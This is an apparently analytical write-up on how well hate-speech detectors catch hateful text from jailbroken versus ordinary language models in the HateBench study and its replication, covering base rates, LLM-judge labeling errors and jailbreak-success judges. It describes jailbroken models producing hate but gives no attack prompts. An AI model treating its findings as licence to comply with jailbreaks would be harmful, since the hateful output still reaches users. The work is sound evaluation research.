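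Researchers can set the detector's threshold in two reasonable ways, which can give different results. Using one threshold for both jailbroken and ordinary outputs shows what a detector already in service would miss. Setting a separate threshold for each, so that the detector flags 5% of the harmless texts in both, shows whether jailbroken hate is harder to distinguish from harmless text in the same style. The results can differ because a jailbreak that makes a model swear may raise the scores of everything the model writes, hateful or not. With a single threshold, recall and false alarms would then both rise, and the higher recall would be weak evidence that the detector can recognize hate.

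HateBench suggests this is a real possibility. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective wrongly flagged about 54% of GPT-4's harmless texts and about 19% of GPT-3.5's. The harmless jailbroken texts are therefore essential to the test, even though they don't affect recall.

An experiment on Android malware by Arp and colleagues shows the value of keeping the base rate constant. They trained and tested two malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps, which came from Chinese app stores in one version and from Google Play in the other. When the malware came from Google Play instead of the Chinese stores, recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846 for one detector and from 0.883 to 0.734 for the other. The base rate was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the drop. The detectors had partly learned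 to tell the app stores apart, and a hate detector might similarly react to a jailbroken persona's style. The comparison is not exact, because Arp and colleagues retrained the detectors for each version, whereas a test of jailbreaks should leave them unchanged.

Researchers could also equalize the base rates by discarding texts, but to bring the jailbroken set down to 14.2% hateful, they would have to discard about 2,945 of its 3,301 hateful texts. Brabec and colleagues argue against such resampling because it makes the estimates less precise. They recommend measuring recall and the false-alarm rate on all the available data, then using the formula to calculate precision for any base rate of interest.

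Every recall figure also needs a confidence interval. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n),

where n is the number of hateful texts. For a recall of 0.896 on the 340 hateful texts in ordinary output, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.896 × 0.104 / 340) = 0.032, which gives an interval from 86.4% to 92.8%. For the 3,301 jailbroken texts the same recall has an interval from 88.6% to 90.6%. The margin for the difference between the two conditions is about 3.4 percentage points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance.

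These intervals are too narrow because the formula treats the texts as independent, but HateBench sent each request to each model three times. If this repetition doubled the variance, the margin for ordinary output would grow from 3.2 to 4.6 points. A better method is to resample whole requests, keeping all the replies to a request together, and see how much recall varies. Neither method accounts for errors in the labels.

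Comparisons within a single model are even less certain. If 340 hateful texts were spread evenly over six models, each model would have about 57, with a margin of error of about eight points. Reducing the overall margin to one point would take about 3,600 hateful texts from plain requests. At the original study's rate of 9.3%, getting that many would take nearly 39,000 plain requests, more than ten times as many as Shen and colleagues sent. A new study should send more plain requests than jailbroken ones, because the scarcity of hateful text from plain requests limits the precision of the comparison.

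## Who decides that a text is hateful

Calculating a detector's recall requires first deciding which texts are hateful. If a harmless text is wrongly labeled hateful and the detector correctly ignores it, the study counts that as a miss. People labeled the texts in the original HateBench study, while a language model labeled most of those in the replication. That model's errors could by themselves make jailbroken hate look easier to detect than ordinary hate, because truly hateful texts are much rarer in ordinary output and wrong labels can therefore make up a larger share of the texts labeled hateful there.

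### How people labeled the original texts

Three hate speech specialists who co-wrote the original study labeled the texts. Two of them independently marked each text as hateful, non-hateful or a refusal. If they disagreed, the third also labeled the text and the majority decided. Shen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846 for this process.

Alpha measures how far labelers agree beyond what chance would produce:

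alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure is calculated as if labelers assigned labels at random, but in the same proportions as the real labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people read the same 100 posts about Ruritanians. Each calls 50 hateful, and they disagree on ten. Random labeling would produce about 50 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. If each calls only ten posts hateful and they still disagree on ten, random labeling would produce about 18 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 10/18 = 0.44. A low alpha can therefore mean that labelers often disagree or that one label is rare.

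In HateBench, agreement between labelers, measured by alpha, was above 0.9 for four of the six models, but only 0.714 for Dolly2 and 0.610 for OPT. Rare labels can lower alpha even when labelers mostly agree, but they explain little of this gap. Labelers who assigned the three labels at random, at the rates they occurred, would disagree on about 62% of OPT's replies and 57% of GPT-3.5's. The reported alphas imply that the labelers actually disagreed on roughly a quarter of OPT's replies and about 3% of GPT-3.5's.

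The likely reason is that OPT and Dolly2 often ramble. They wrote the longest replies in the study, and Becker and colleagues found that the smaller models sometimes produced unstructured or nonsensical text. A reply might open with an insult to Ruritanians, turn into a quarrel between two unnamed forum users and end by praising Ruritanian cooking. One labeler may mark it as hateful because of the insult, while another decides that the text as a whole attacks nobody, and neither would be clearly wrong. OPT and Dolly2 supplied 861 of the 3,641 hateful texts, so it would be useful to know each detector's recall with and without those texts.

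High agreement among three colleagues also doesn't mean that other people would agree with them. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) calculated alpha for three existing datasets of social media posts, each with three human labels per post. Alpha was 0.78 for the Spanish dataset and about 0.5 for the two English ones, where the labelers were unanimous on about 70% of posts. The HateBench labelers agreed with each other more, perhaps because they were specialists working from one definition.

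### The language model that labeled the replication

An LLM judge is a language model that labels texts in place of people. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. They gave it the United Nations definition, some examples, a warning that profanity is not necessarily hate, and the reply to be labeled, but not the request that had produced the reply.

The replication first tested its judge on the 7,838 texts that already had human labels, and the judge agreed with the human label on 86.4% of them. It labeled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful, which was 18% of the non-hateful texts. It labeled 270 hateful texts as non-hateful and found about 92% of the hateful ones. When the only choice was hateful or not hateful, its accuracy was 86.6%, the same as the original study reported for TweetHate. The judge was therefore about as accurate as the best of the detectors it was used to grade.

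The researchers then hand-labeled 900 of the new texts, 100 from each model, and the judge agreed with their labels on 87.6%. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS inflated this figure because they wrote no hate, mostly refused, and produced no disagreements. The five models not made by OpenAI wrote 91% of the hateful texts, and agreement on the texts from those models was only 81%.

| Source of the text | Alpha among human labelers | Judge's mismatch with people, original texts | Judge's mismatch with people, new texts |
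|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.951 | 6.2% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.961 | 16.7% | 17% |
| Vicuna | 0.930 | 7.0% | not reported |
| Dolly2 | 0.714 | 16.5% | 22% |
| OPT | 0.610 | 28.9% | 36% |

The mismatches for OPT and Dolly2 may partly reflect texts that the human labelers also disagreed on. That explanation does not fit GPT-4, where the labelers agreed most and the judge still differed from them on one text in six. On the new texts, all of GPT-4's mismatches were refusals that the judge had labeled non-hateful. On the original texts, the judge's most common error for every model was labeling harmless text hateful. More than half of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, so the judge may have treated swearing as hate despite the warning.

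The examples in the judge's instructions may also have led it to mislabel ordinary rudeness as hate. Two of the four examples of hateful text are abusive but mention no identity group, although the United Nations definition requires the abuse to be about who someone is.

The judge's accuracy also varied with the group a text was about. Its F1 on the original texts was 0.96 for Christians but about 0.75 for Asian people and 0.76 for Black people. A detector may therefore seem weak on texts about Asian or Black people partly because the labels are wrong.

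### How wrong labels distort recall

Suppose a judge with about the same error rates as GPT-5-mini labels a set of 300 hateful and 700 harmless texts. It labels 276 of the hateful texts and 126 of the harmless ones as hateful, 402 in total. The detector under test has a true recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its apparent recall is the share of those 402 texts that it flags.

If the detector's errors are independent of the judge's, it flags 90% of the 276 hateful texts and 10% of the 126 harmless texts that the judge mislabeled as hateful. That makes 261 flags, for an apparent recall of 65%. Most of the other 35%, which count as misses, are harmless texts that the detector was right not to flag.

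The result changes if the detector and the judge tend to make the same mistakes. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector wrongly flags 70 harmless texts. If the judge mislabeled all 70, apparent recall rises to 79%. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 18% could flag all 126 mislabeled texts.

| | Independent errors, 10% false alarms | Shared errors, 10% false alarms | Shared errors, 18% false alarms |
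|---|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 276 correct labels | 248 | 248 | 248 |
| Flags among the 126 wrong labels | 13 | 70 | 126 |
| Apparent recall | 65% | 79% | 93% |

All three detectors catch 90% of the truly hateful texts. The one with the most false alarms has the highest apparent recall because the judge labels some non-hateful texts as hateful, so false alarms on those texts count as correct detections.

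### The standard correction

If the errors are independent and the judge's false-label rate is known, a simple formula recovers the true recall:

true recall = (B − eD) / (J − eN)

N is the number of texts, J the number that the judge labels hateful, D the number that the detector flags, and B the number that both the judge and the detector mark as hateful. The judge's false-label rate, e, is the share of harmless texts that it calls hateful. In the example with independent errors, the detector flags 270 hateful and 70 harmless texts, so D is 340 and

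(261 − 0.18 × 340) / (402 − 0.18 × 1,000) = 199.8 / 222 = 0.90.

The formula works because the judge labels as hateful a share s of the hateful texts and a share e of the harmless ones. Subtracting eD from B leaves (s − e) times the number of hateful texts the detector flagged, and subtracting eN from J leaves (s − e) times the total number of hateful texts. Dividing the first result by the second cancels (s − e) and leaves the true recall.

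The correction assumes that the human labels used to estimate e are right and that e is the same in the new texts. It also assumes that, among texts of the same true class, the judge is no more likely to err on those the detector gets wrong than on the others. With the shared errors in the middle column of the table, the formula gives a recall of 116%. Recall can't exceed 100%, so this result shows that an assumption has failed, but a milder failure could produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

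Small errors in estimating e matter too. If labeling errors are independent, using 0.15 instead of 0.18 gives a recall of 83%, and using 0.20 gives 96%. A few hundred hand-labeled texts may not give a precise enough estimate of e to detect a difference of a few points between ordinary and jailbroken output.

### Why ordinary output suffers more

In the replication, the judge labeled as hateful 734 of the 4,369 ordinary replies that were not refusals and 4,320 of the 6,584 jailbroken ones. If it had mislabeled 18% of harmless ordinary replies, it would have produced nearly 800 hateful labels even if none of the ordinary replies were hateful. It produced only 734, so its false-label rate on ordinary replies must have been below 18%.

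Even a much lower rate would matter. The table assumes that the judge finds 92% of hateful texts and has the same false-label rate in both conditions. It also assumes that the detector has a true recall of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and errors independent of the judge's.

| Judge's false-label rate | Wrong hateful labels, ordinary | Wrong hateful labels, jailbroken | Apparent recall, ordinary | Apparent recall, jailbroken |
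|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 1% | 82% | 89% |
| 10% | 55% | 5% | 46% | 86% |

The detector performs equally well in both conditions, but it appears to catch a larger share of the hateful text produced through jailbreaking. Labels like these could hide a real drop in recall under jailbreaks, or make it look like an improvement.

But the judge may well make more errors on harmless jailbroken texts because they contain more swearing. If it mislabeled 2% of harmless ordinary texts and 18% of harmless jailbroken ones, apparent recall would be 82% in both conditions and the bias would disappear. Becker and colleagues report the judge's errors by source model and by group, but not separately for ordinary and jailbroken texts. They could calculate those rates from the original texts, which have human labels for both conditions.

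The original study's human labels are probably much better, but they have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the labelers had wrongly called 2% of harmless texts hateful in each condition, about 41 of the 340 ordinary texts labeled hateful (12%) would actually be harmless, compared with about 1% of the 3,301 jailbroken texts labeled hateful.

### When the judge and the detector share errors

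OpenAI makes both the judge, GPT-5-mini, and omni-moderation, the detector that scored best on the judge's labels. Becker and colleagues think this likely explains omni-moderation's lead. Its recall rose from 0.854 on the original texts with human labels to 0.871 on the new texts with the judge's labels. Recall fell by 1 to 18 points for all seven other detectors with recall figures for both sets.

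That pattern fits the example above, in which wrong labels lower the apparent recall of every detector except those that share the judge's mistakes. But the texts and thresholds also changed, so the comparison cannot show whether wrong labels caused the pattern. Scoring every detector on the original texts twice, once against the human labels and once against the judge's, would be a better test, and the replication produced everything needed for it.

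Becker and colleagues support using a judge by citing Piot and colleagues, who found that LLM labels can rank detectors in roughly the right order even when many individual labels are wrong. Piot and colleagues asked three small open-weight models to label posts as hateful or not, without giving them a definition or examples. Two of the models agreed with the human majority hardly more than chance, and the third, Mistral Nemo, did only somewhat better. On one English dataset, Nemo missed 620 hateful posts but wrongly labelled 7,175 harmless ones as hateful.

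The researchers simulated detectors of varying quality by randomly flipping some of the human labels, with more flips making a worse detector. They ranked these detectors by F1, first against the human labels and then against each model's. Nemo's labels reproduced the human ranking almost perfectly. Labels from DeepSeek's smaller model largely reversed it on one dataset. The other two models' labels also typically shifted the F1 scores by about 0.35, even where the ranking was mostly right.

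This experiment offers little reassurance about omni-moderation. A real detector and the judge may both misclassify a compliment that contains swearing, but the simulated detectors' errors were random flips, unrelated to the judge's mistakes, so the experiment could not test the effect of shared errors. The question about jailbreaks also depends on a detector's recall in two conditions, which a correct ranking of detectors does not provide.

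### Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded

Researchers who study jailbreaks also rely on automated judges, and the choice of judge can affect their results considerably. In an early example, *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether replies were harmful and checked it against 300 hand-labeled replies. Its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.66. Because it missed about a third of the harmful replies, the researchers described their results as a lower bound.

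Those figures imply that the judge mislabeled about 4% of the harmless replies in the check. Yet it labeled only 0.23% of GPT-4's replies to plain requests as harmful. Its false-label rate must therefore have been far lower on plain requests than in the mixed sample, so a single error rate cannot describe both conditions.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several newer judges on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to harmful requests inside jailbreaks, with obvious refusals already removed. Human labelers counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply fully answered the original request. On a sample of 100 replies, three labelers scored 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance.

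Human labelers marked 22% of the jailbreaks as successful. One automated judge found almost all of these but also counted so many failures as successes that it would have put the success rate at 92%. Another, built on the safety classifier Llama Guard, found none of the successes but was still 78% accurate because it classified all the failures correctly.

Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call jailbreak noise, the irrelevant material that a jailbreak adds to a reply. Their judge, JailMeter, splits the reply into pieces, keeps those relevant to the original request, and repeats the selection until it stops improving. It then judges whether the jailbreak succeeded. On a benchmark that Huang and colleagues built around their own definition of success, JailMeter reached 97% accuracy, compared with 88% for its final step alone.

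A more capable model is not always a better judge. JailMeter was less accurate with GPT-4o than with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and StrongREJECT, an existing method with strict criteria, found no successful jailbreaks when it ran on GPT-5.1. So replacing GPT-5-mini with a newer model would not guarantee better labels for HateBench.

Success rates from jailbreak studies also cannot replace labels for hate, because these judges measure something different from HateBench. If a reply contains a hateful sentence but fails to complete the task, JailMeter would count the jailbreak as a failure, while HateBench would count the text as hateful.

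### Models disagree about what counts as hate

Some label errors are plain mistakes, but others come from different ideas of what hate is. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. The systems included omni-moderation, Perspective and general-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing only the group named in a sentence showed how each system treated the same statement about 125 groups.

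Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the systems' scores was above 0.2. The scores may differ partly because the systems use their scales differently, since OpenAI's service flags text that scores 0.5 but Mistral's does not. But the general-purpose models also applied different thresholds to different groups.

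The disagreement was clearer for friendly sentences that contained a slur. When the slur was against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service averaged between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude seems to treat the slur itself as hateful, whereas OpenAI's service seems to give more weight to the friendly message. The study has no human labels to show which is right. There is a good case for calling such sentences hateful under the United Nations definition, which covers pejorative language about a group.

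Other studies found that a model's labels can change with who seems to be speaking or judging. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity to a text changed the labels that four language models gave it. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), mismatches with human labels varied with both the model and the personality researchers had assigned it. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews similar evidence and concludes that language models share no single, stable notion of hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (2026) warns that hate speech labeling may transfer poorly to language models even when some benchmarks suggest otherwise.

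These disagreements probably affect jailbroken output more than ordinary output, because the foul-mouthed personas in the HateBench jailbreaks produce more texts that are crude but friendly. When a detector lets such a text through, the result counts as a miss if the study labels the text hateful and as a correct pass if it labels the text harmless.

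## What the direct comparisons found

In the HateBench data, OpenAI's text-moderation caught about 92% of the hateful content produced with jailbreaking and about 63% of the hateful content produced without it. Neither main study reports recall separately for the two conditions, so these figures are reconstructed from the totals that Shen and colleagues published. Becker and colleagues state in their replication that detectors do worse on jailbroken output, but the rest of their results suggest the opposite. Jailbreaking may not have caused the higher recall, because the two sets of hateful content probably came from different mixes of models.

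### Eight detectors on the original texts

Shen and colleagues found 62 English hate speech detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They kept four that were popular and used a suitable definition of hate, then added Perspective, text-moderation and the two versions of Detoxify. The recall, precision and macro-F1 below are their results for ordinary and jailbroken output combined. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the lowest and highest recall each detector could have had on jailbroken hate alone.

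| Detector | Recall | Precision | Macro-F1 | Possible recall on jailbroken hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.867 | 0.774 | 0.821 | 85.3% to 95.6% |
| text-moderation | 0.896 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 88.5% to 98.8% |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.858 | 0.724 | 0.782 | 84.3% to 94.6% |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.760 | 0.691 | 0.730 | 73.5% to 83.8% |
| LFTW | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.825 | 82.9% to 93.2% |
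| TweetHate | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.864 | 78.8% to 89.1% |
| HSBERT | 0.895 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 88.4% to 98.7% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.814 | 0.704 | 0.755 | 79.5% to 89.8% |

TweetHate has the best F1 but misses almost a fifth of the hateful texts. HSBERT catches as large a share of them as text-moderation does, but flags about 31% of the harmless texts, compared with 19% for text-moderation. F1 is therefore a poor guide to which detector misses the fewest hateful texts.

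The ranges in the last column are narrow because 3,301 of the 3,641 hateful texts came from jailbroken requests. Text-moderation caught about 3,262 hateful texts in all. If these included all 340 ordinary ones, it caught 2,922 jailbroken ones, or 88.5%. If they included no ordinary ones, it caught 3,262 jailbroken ones, or 98.8%. For a detector with overall recall R, the general rule is

(3,641R − 340) / 3,301 ≤ recall on jailbroken hate ≤ 3,641R / 3,301.

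Based on the totals, even the weakest detector must have caught nearly three quarters of the jailbroken hate. But recall on the 340 ordinary texts could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the totals don't show which kind of hate the detectors missed more often.

Shen and colleagues compare detectors' macro-F1 scores on ordinary and jailbroken output, and conclude that detectors perform "similarly or slightly better" on jailbroken models. They give both scores for only one detector, text-moderation, which scored 0.798 on ordinary output and 0.814 on jailbroken output.

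### Recall in each condition

The two scores for text-moderation, together with its overall recall and precision, are enough to work out its recall in each condition. Let a be the number of ordinary hateful texts that it flagged and b the number of ordinary harmless texts that it flagged. It flagged about 3,262 hateful and 780 harmless texts overall, so on jailbroken output it must have had A = 3,262 − a hits and B = 780 − b false alarms. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which gives two equations:

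½ × [2a / (a + b + 340) + 2(2,051 − b) / (4,442 − a − b)] = 0.798

½ × [2A / (A + B + 3,301) + 2(2,146 − B) / (7,593 − A − B)] = 0.814

The solution is a ≈ 215 and b ≈ 105.

| | Ordinary output | Jailbroken output |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 340 | 3,301 |
| Caught | 215 | 3,047 |
| Missed | 125 | 254 |
| Recall | 63% | 92% |
| Harmless texts | 2,051 | 2,146 |
| False alarms | 105 | 675 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 31% |
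| Hate-class F1 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| Requests sent | 3,672 | 7,344 |
| Missed hateful texts per 100 requests | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The ordinary score of 0.798 alone is consistent with any ordinary recall from about 47% to 100%. As that recall rises, the jailbroken score implied by the totals rises steadily from 0.800 to 0.838, so only one solution gives the jailbroken score of 0.814.

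This reconstruction assumes that the human labels are correct and that all the published scores for text-moderation come from the same set of verdicts, made at one threshold. Because the published scores are rounded, recall could be anywhere from about 61% to 66% on ordinary texts, and 92% or 93% on jailbroken ones. With only 340 ordinary hateful texts, the margin of error is about five percentage points, or somewhat more because many of them are repeated replies to the same request. Rounding and sampling error are each far too small to explain the 29-point gap.

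The reconstruction also depends on 0.798 and 0.814 being macro-F1 scores, as Shen and colleagues say they are. The totals confirm it. Hate-class F1 equals

2 × hits / (texts flagged + hateful texts),

so the score for two sets combined is a weighted average of their separate scores and must lie between them. Text-moderation's overall hate-class F1 is 0.849, which is not between 0.798 and 0.814. Macro-F1 does not follow this rule, which is why the overall macro-F1 of 0.852 can be higher than the score in either condition.

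Text-moderation's miss rate fell from 37% to 8% under the jailbreaks, about as steeply as the rate of hateful replies rose. The two changes almost cancel out. A plain request had a 3.4% chance of producing hateful text that the detector missed, and a jailbroken request had a 3.5% chance. Across these six models, the jailbreaks therefore produced a great deal more hateful text but hardly any more undetected hateful text per request. (For a model that always refuses the plain request, any undetected hate under a jailbreak would still be an increase.)

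The higher recall came with six times the false-alarm rate. Text-moderation seems to have given jailbroken output higher scores in general, probably because of the swearing. It was about as good at telling hateful from harmless text in jailbroken output as in ordinary output. The average of its recall and the share of harmless texts it correctly passed was 79% for ordinary output and 80% for jailbroken output.

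Raising the detector's threshold for jailbroken output until it flagged only 5% of harmless jailbroken texts would reduce its recall on jailbroken hate to about 61%, close to the 63% for ordinary hate. This is a rough calculation that assumes the scores for hateful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width. However, a service does not know which texts came from a jailbreak and would probably use one threshold for all of them. With a single threshold, it would miss a smaller share of the jailbroken hate but flag nearly a third of the harmless jailbroken texts.

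### Further evidence from the editing experiment

The replication also supports this conclusion without relying on F1. For their experiment on editing hateful text, Shen and colleagues needed texts that Perspective, text-moderation and TweetHate had all flagged. Becker and colleagues found that 95% of the texts that met this condition were jailbroken, compared with 91% of all the hateful texts, so all three detectors must have flagged a larger share of the jailbroken hateful texts than of the others.

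Jailbroken texts made up 91% of the hateful texts (3,301, against 340 ordinary ones) but 95% of those that all three detectors flagged. A jailbroken hateful text was therefore about twice as likely as an ordinary one to get a flag from all three detectors (95/3,301 divided by 5/340 is 1.96). Allowing for rounding in the 95%, the ratio is between about 1.8 and 2.2.

TweetHate caught about 2,942 hateful texts, so the pool can't be larger than that if the threshold was the same. Five percent of 2,942 is 147, which is 43% of the ordinary hateful texts. So more than half of the ordinary hateful texts got past at least one of the three detectors, though not necessarily the same one each time.

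### Differences between models

The model that wrote a text affects the scores far more than the jailbreak does. Text-moderation's macro-F1 ranges from 0.658 on GPT-4's texts to 0.909 on Vicuna's, a difference of 0.25, while the difference with and without the jailbreak is 0.016. But a low F1 does not necessarily mean a detector misses hate.

Perspective caught a slightly larger share of the hate speech from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5, but it also raised more false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was 19% on GPT-3.5's texts and 54% on GPT-4's. Combining these rates with its macro-F1 scores, 0.878 on GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on GPT-4, gives a recall of about 94% for GPT-3.5 and 98% for GPT-4. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are probably unable to identify hate speech from more capable models, but Perspective's lower score on GPT-4 comes from false alarms rather than missed hate speech.

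The replication makes a similar calculation possible for three more models. Becker and colleagues ran Perspective on the same texts with almost the same overall results, but reported hate-class F1 instead of macro-F1. The two scores together determine both recall and the false-alarm rate. (The gain that they report for GPT-3.5, from 0.878 to 0.933, is almost entirely due to the change of formula, since the original verdicts give a hate-class F1 of 0.932.)

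| Source of the text | Perspective's recall | Perspective's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 54% |
| Vicuna | 97% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 19% |
| Baichuan2 | 82% | 11% |
| Dolly2 | 74% | 13% |
| OPT | 62% | 18% |

This method does not work for Baichuan2, because if the replication's score came from the same verdicts as the original score, the F1 for harmless texts would have to be slightly above 1, which is impossible. The Baichuan2 row instead comes from subtracting the estimates for the other five models from Perspective's overall totals. This implies a macro-F1 of 0.856, close to the 0.855 reported in the original study, so the estimates for the other models are probably close too.

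These differences matter because the ordinary hate may have come mostly from models whose hateful text is hard to detect. A model that refuses hostile requests produces little ordinary hate but may produce a lot under a jailbreak. In an extreme case, all 340 ordinary hateful texts would have come from Dolly2 and OPT, in proportion to how much hate each wrote. Even if Perspective then detected the same share of each model's hate with and without a jailbreak, its recall would be 70% on ordinary hate and 88% on jailbroken hate, an 18-point gap caused only by the mix of models.

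Text-moderation's gap is larger, at 29 points, but it is a different detector, and its results may vary more between models. Human labelers also disagreed most about the texts from Dolly2 and OPT, so some of the apparent misses may be texts that other readers would not call hateful. The reconstruction is good evidence that text-moderation did not miss a larger share of the hateful text from jailbroken models than of the other hateful text in this dataset, but it is much weaker evidence that jailbreaking a given model makes its hateful text easier to catch.

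The data needed to separate these effects already exist. Shen and colleagues deposited files on Zenodo, a research data repository, that list which model wrote each text, whether the request was jailbroken, and the human label. Another file shows how six detectors classified the texts. Access is restricted because the files contain hate speech and attack code, but a researcher with access could calculate the detectors' recall for each language model, with and without jailbreaking.

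### Why the replication seems to disagree

A single sentence by Becker and colleagues contradicts all this: "detector performance consistently drops for jailbroken outputs". The sentence refers to a chart comparing each detector's F1 on ordinary and jailbroken output. They add that the two scores differ by at least 0.1 for every detector, a larger difference than in the original study.

Two other statements in the same paragraph are inconsistent with a drop in F1 on jailbroken output. One is that HSBERT did better on ordinary output in the original study but not in the replication. If every detector had done worse on jailbroken output, HSBERT would still have done better on ordinary output. Since its two scores differ by at least 0.1, its F1 must have risen by at least that much under the jailbreaks.

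The other statement is that BERT-HateXplain scored below 0.5 on ordinary output. Its overall F1 was 0.722 on the original texts and 0.725 on the new ones. Overall hate-class F1 always lies between the scores for ordinary and jailbroken output, so its score on jailbroken output must be higher than the overall score. Given the numbers of hateful and harmless texts in each condition, that score must be at least about 0.74 on the original texts and 0.75 on the new ones. If the chart uses the same F1 and thresholds as the paper's tables, it must therefore show a large rise for this detector.

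The difference in base rate alone would produce a rise of the size Becker and colleagues describe. If each detector had the same recall and false-alarm rate in both conditions, its hate-class F1 on the new texts would be at least 0.13 higher for jailbroken output. BERT-HateXplain's score would rise from 0.54 to 0.77 on the new texts and from 0.42 to 0.78 on the original texts.

A drop of 0.1 would require implausible results from some detectors. Perspective, for example, would have to catch well over 80% of the ordinary hate while flagging fewer than 4% of the harmless ordinary texts, although it flagged 17% of all the harmless texts in the new set. The sentence most likely reverses the direction of the difference. If so, there was no drop, and no need for the paper's proposed explanation that jailbreaks push texts closer to the detectors' thresholds.

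The replication's gap is in hate-class F1 and the original study's is in macro-F1, so the larger gap in the replication doesn't show a stronger effect either. In the reconstruction for text-moderation, the same verdicts give a gap of 0.016 in macro-F1 and about 0.22 in hate-class F1.

The replication's text contains at least one other mistake. It reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged another 508. But the original dataset has only 222 texts about gay people, and the new one has 314. Even counting refusals, the replication generated only 486 texts per group, so 508 false alarms for one group are impossible. The number may come from another dataset or from counting some texts more than once.

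The tables are more useful, except for text-moderation's results on the original texts. The replication reports a precision of 0.844 and a recall of 0.848, which would make F1 0.846, but it reports 0.838. The accuracy does not match either, so the table below leaves that detector out. The possible recall in the last column is calculated as before, from the 5,054 texts that the replication counts as hateful, of which 4,320 are jailbroken.

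| Detector | Recall, original texts | Recall, new texts | Precision, new texts | Hate-class F1, new texts | Possible recall on new jailbroken hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.912 | 0.891 | 85% to 100% |
| Perspective | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.812 | 0.835 | 83% to 100% |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.911 | 0.754 | 0.872 | 0.809 | 71% to 88% |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.917 | 0.786 | 0.846 | 0.814 | 75% to 92% |
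| LFTW | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.845 | 0.816 | 75% to 92% |
| TweetHate | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.891 | 0.824 | 73% to 90% |
| HSBERT | 0.907 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.795 | 68% to 85% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.772 | 0.725 | 63% to 80% |

Most detectors missed a larger share of the hateful texts in the new set than in the original one. The increase is not evidence about jailbreaks, because jailbroken texts make up less of the hateful content in the new set (85%, compared with 91% in the original), and the models, thresholds and labels also changed. A language model supplied most of the new labels, so even the ranges in the last column are less certain than those for the original study.

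The new results also provide little evidence about how well detectors handle hate from recent OpenAI models. Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors still do significantly worse on newer models such as GPT-4 or GPT-5. But GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful text in the replication, so detectors could not be tested on hate from either model. The scores for GPT-4 come from the original texts, where Perspective's main problem was false alarms.

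### Human-written hate

Shen and colleagues found that six of the eight detectors scored lower on comments by people than on text from any of the models. The exceptions were Perspective, which scored lower on GPT-4's text, and TweetHate, which scored lower on OPT's. The comments came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of 39,565 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Macro-F1 on this corpus ranged from 0.543 for Detoxify (Unbiased) to 0.742 for TweetHate.

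The authors offer a partial explanation for why detectors trained on human posts work on machine text. They plotted samples of human and machine text on a map that places similar texts close together. The human comments were more scattered and partly overlapped with the models' texts. GPT-4's texts were the furthest from the human comments. This fits the idea that machine-written hate is more uniform, but the map does not show which texts the detectors missed.

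These F1 scores do not give recall on human-written hate, so they cannot show whether detectors miss a larger share of human-written hate than of jailbroken hate. More than 11,000 paid workers labeled the comments, while three specialists labeled the model output, so some of the difference in scores may come from how the two groups judged borderline texts.

The choice of human dataset matters just as much. Text-moderation's score of 0.814 on jailbroken output is much better than its 0.632 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus but much worse than its 0.999 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that researchers wrote to probe detectors. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have used HateCheck in training.

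Becker and colleagues also found lower scores on human comments, from 0.472 for BERT-HateXplain to 0.663 for TweetHate. They write that most detectors scored at least 0.1 worse on the corpus than in the original study, but in their table only Perspective, LFTW and OpenAI's detector did. For OpenAI, they tested omni-moderation instead of text-moderation. The change from macro-F1 to hate-class F1 probably explains part of the difference.

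## Explicit and implied hate: which kind jailbreaks produce and which kind detectors miss

The two jailbreaks in the HateBench studies seem to have produced mostly explicit hate, which detectors catch best. Detectors do much worse on implied hate, which language models often write without a jailbreak.

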